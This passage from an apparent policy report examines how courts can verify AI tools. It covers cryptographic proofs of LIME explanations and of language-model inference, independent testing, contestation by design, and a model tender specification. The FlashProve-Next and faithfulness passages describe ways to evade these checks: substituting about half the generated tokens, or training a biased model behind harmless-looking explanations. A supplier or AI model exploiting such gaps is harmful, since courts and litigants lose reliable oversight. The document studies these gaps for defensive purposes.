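The supplier first commits to the model's weights and a random number, and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them. The customer adds another random number when she submits her case. The two numbers together determine the altered copies of her case, so neither side can pick convenient ones. The supplier then proves that the committed model gave the reported answers for those copies, and that the importance figures fit the answers almost as well as possible. To save work, the proof checks the finished figures without repeating the search that produced them.

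For standard LIME with 300 altered copies, the proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce. It was at most 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in about 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes. The models were small for modern AI but similar in scale to many risk scores. They were either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or groups of five or six decision trees, and they used 14 to 23 input features.

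The proof establishes that the supplier computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method, but not that the method is faithful to the model. If LIME with the agreed settings names missed hearings as the main factor when the address affects the model's output more, the supplier can still prove that LIME produced that explanation.

Yadav and colleagues list faithfulness and resistance to manipulation as separate requirements, and note that a supplier could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the supplier trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but only for a 512-token challenge, which is a tiny fraction of a normal training run.

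### Proofs for language models

Proving what a language model did takes far more computation, although the technology is improving quickly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured small GPT-2 models on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used a single graphics processor for a much larger model. The figures show what is feasible, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the hardware and tasks differ.

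| Source | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, but only 1,024 tokens at a time. A court file can be far longer.

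These systems prove that a particular model produced a particular text. An appeal court could use them to confirm that the supplier had not switched models, but not to find out whether article 12 affected the draft.

Sable proves computations by a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding makes results vary. In one test, that version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, so the court would have to write its draft with the whole-number version for the proof to apply to that draft. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and its proofs would eventually leak secret weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are public. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation, so an auditor with those weights and suitable hardware could simply rerun the whole-number version. The proof is more useful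 to somebody without such hardware, who can check it on one ordinary processor core in 19 seconds.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that commercial providers do not run whole-number versions. His system leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and proves randomly selected parts of the work, but it has to tolerate some errors. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. The system may still catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it could miss a single added "not" that changes the meaning of a judgment. Reducing the tolerance from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

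### Testing by an independent body

Testing is the most realistic option for most drafting and search tools. The testers should answer to the judiciary and choose cases the supplier hasn't seen. Testing should start before the court relies on a tool and continue afterwards on a random sample of real cases, because both the software and the cases change.

The body should publish a failure rate for each stated criterion, as well as the system's overall accuracy. Suppose the supplier says that missed hearings are the main reason for a "high risk" label whenever the notice lists them first. The body draws 1,000 such notices at random, applies the agreed test and finds that 80 are wrong. The failure rate is 8%, with a margin of error of a little under two percentage points. If most of the 80 come from districts on Dorn's side of the river, the body should publish that too, because the overall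 rate would not show it.

A judge can use such a rate to decide how much to trust a notice, but Dorn still needs the right to rerun his own case.

Published rates also lose their meaning if the supplier changes the product. Kroll and colleagues describe this problem with American voting machines, where officials sometimes replaced the certified software with uncertified updates. To prevent this, the testing body can publish a cryptographic commitment to the version it tested, and the court's system can refuse to run any other. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but people have to trust the court's system to check the version.

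### Contestation by design

Metikoš argues in his dissertation, *Enabling contestation*, that judiciaries should take technical and organisational measures while developing an AI system. He treats the right to an explanation as a substantive requirement to design the system so that its decisions can be contested, as well as a procedural right that a litigant uses afterwards. Dorn's right to an explanation is of little use if the court bought a tool that nobody can explain.

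In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan looks for a legal basis in Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems. She connects that duty with the right to an explanation of automated decisions. The connection is sensible, but it places only a limited obligation on courts, because the right rarely covers decisions that judges make. For now, a court that wants checkable criteria will mostly have to ask for them in the contract.

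One objection is the cost. Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a small court can't employ cryptographers or run hundreds of tests after every update. A national judicial council or ministry could pay for one set of tests for every court that uses the product. It should also match the effort to the use, since a short points table for bail is easy to check and a tool that sorts incoming mail hardly needs a zero-knowledge proof.

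Procurement is also difficult because requirements can be too vague or too detailed. Any bidder can respond to a request for an "explainable" system by attaching a LIME chart. Detailed requirements may put off small suppliers or favour the one company that already meets them. Courts can reduce that risk by specifying what an outsider must be able to check and letting bidders choose the technology.

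Reliance on commercial language models is harder to overcome. A supplier that rents a model usually can't disclose its weights, prevent updates or keep an old version running until an appeal. A court can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it may get worse drafts and will need staff to operate the model. A court that prefers a rented model can limit it to tasks where people can check the result directly, such as finding a passage in the file. A court can reasonably refuse to use a rented model to propose detention if nobody can test the same version later.

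### A specification for a tender

A court could adapt the figures below to its budget and to what is at stake in its cases.

1. **Scores and predictions.** The supplier provides the complete formula or rules. If it offers an opaque model, it also builds the best interpretable model it can from the same data, and an independent body compares the two on cases that neither has seen.
2. **Stated criteria.** The supplier lists every criterion that its notices or drafts may give as a reason. For each one, it states what the reason claims and which result would prove that claim false.
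3. **Facts taken from documents.** The system shows each fact beside its source passage. Both parties can correct it before the system applies any rule or calculates a score.
4. **Fixed versions.** The supplier publishes a commitment to each version, including its settings and standing instructions. The court's system runs only versions that have passed the tests.
5. **Records and reruns.** The court keeps the records needed to repeat each case. Until the last possible appeal has ended, an affected person's expert may run at least 50 variations of that person's case on the original version.
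6. **Independent tests.** The court appoints the testers and sets their fee in the contract. They test every new version, and a random sample of real cases each year. They publish the failure rate of each criterion, the number of cases and any large differences between groups.
7. **Pass mark.** For each criterion, the tests must show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. This takes at least 149 randomly chosen cases, even if none of them fails.
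8. **Rented models.** The supplier obtains the model provider's written promise to keep the tested version available for the period in item 5. Without that promise, the court does not use the model for scores, predictions or proposed outcomes.
9. **Failure.** If a criterion misses the pass mark, the court stops showing judges the outputs that depend on it and informs the people whose cases it may have affected. The supplier pays for the correction and the new tests.
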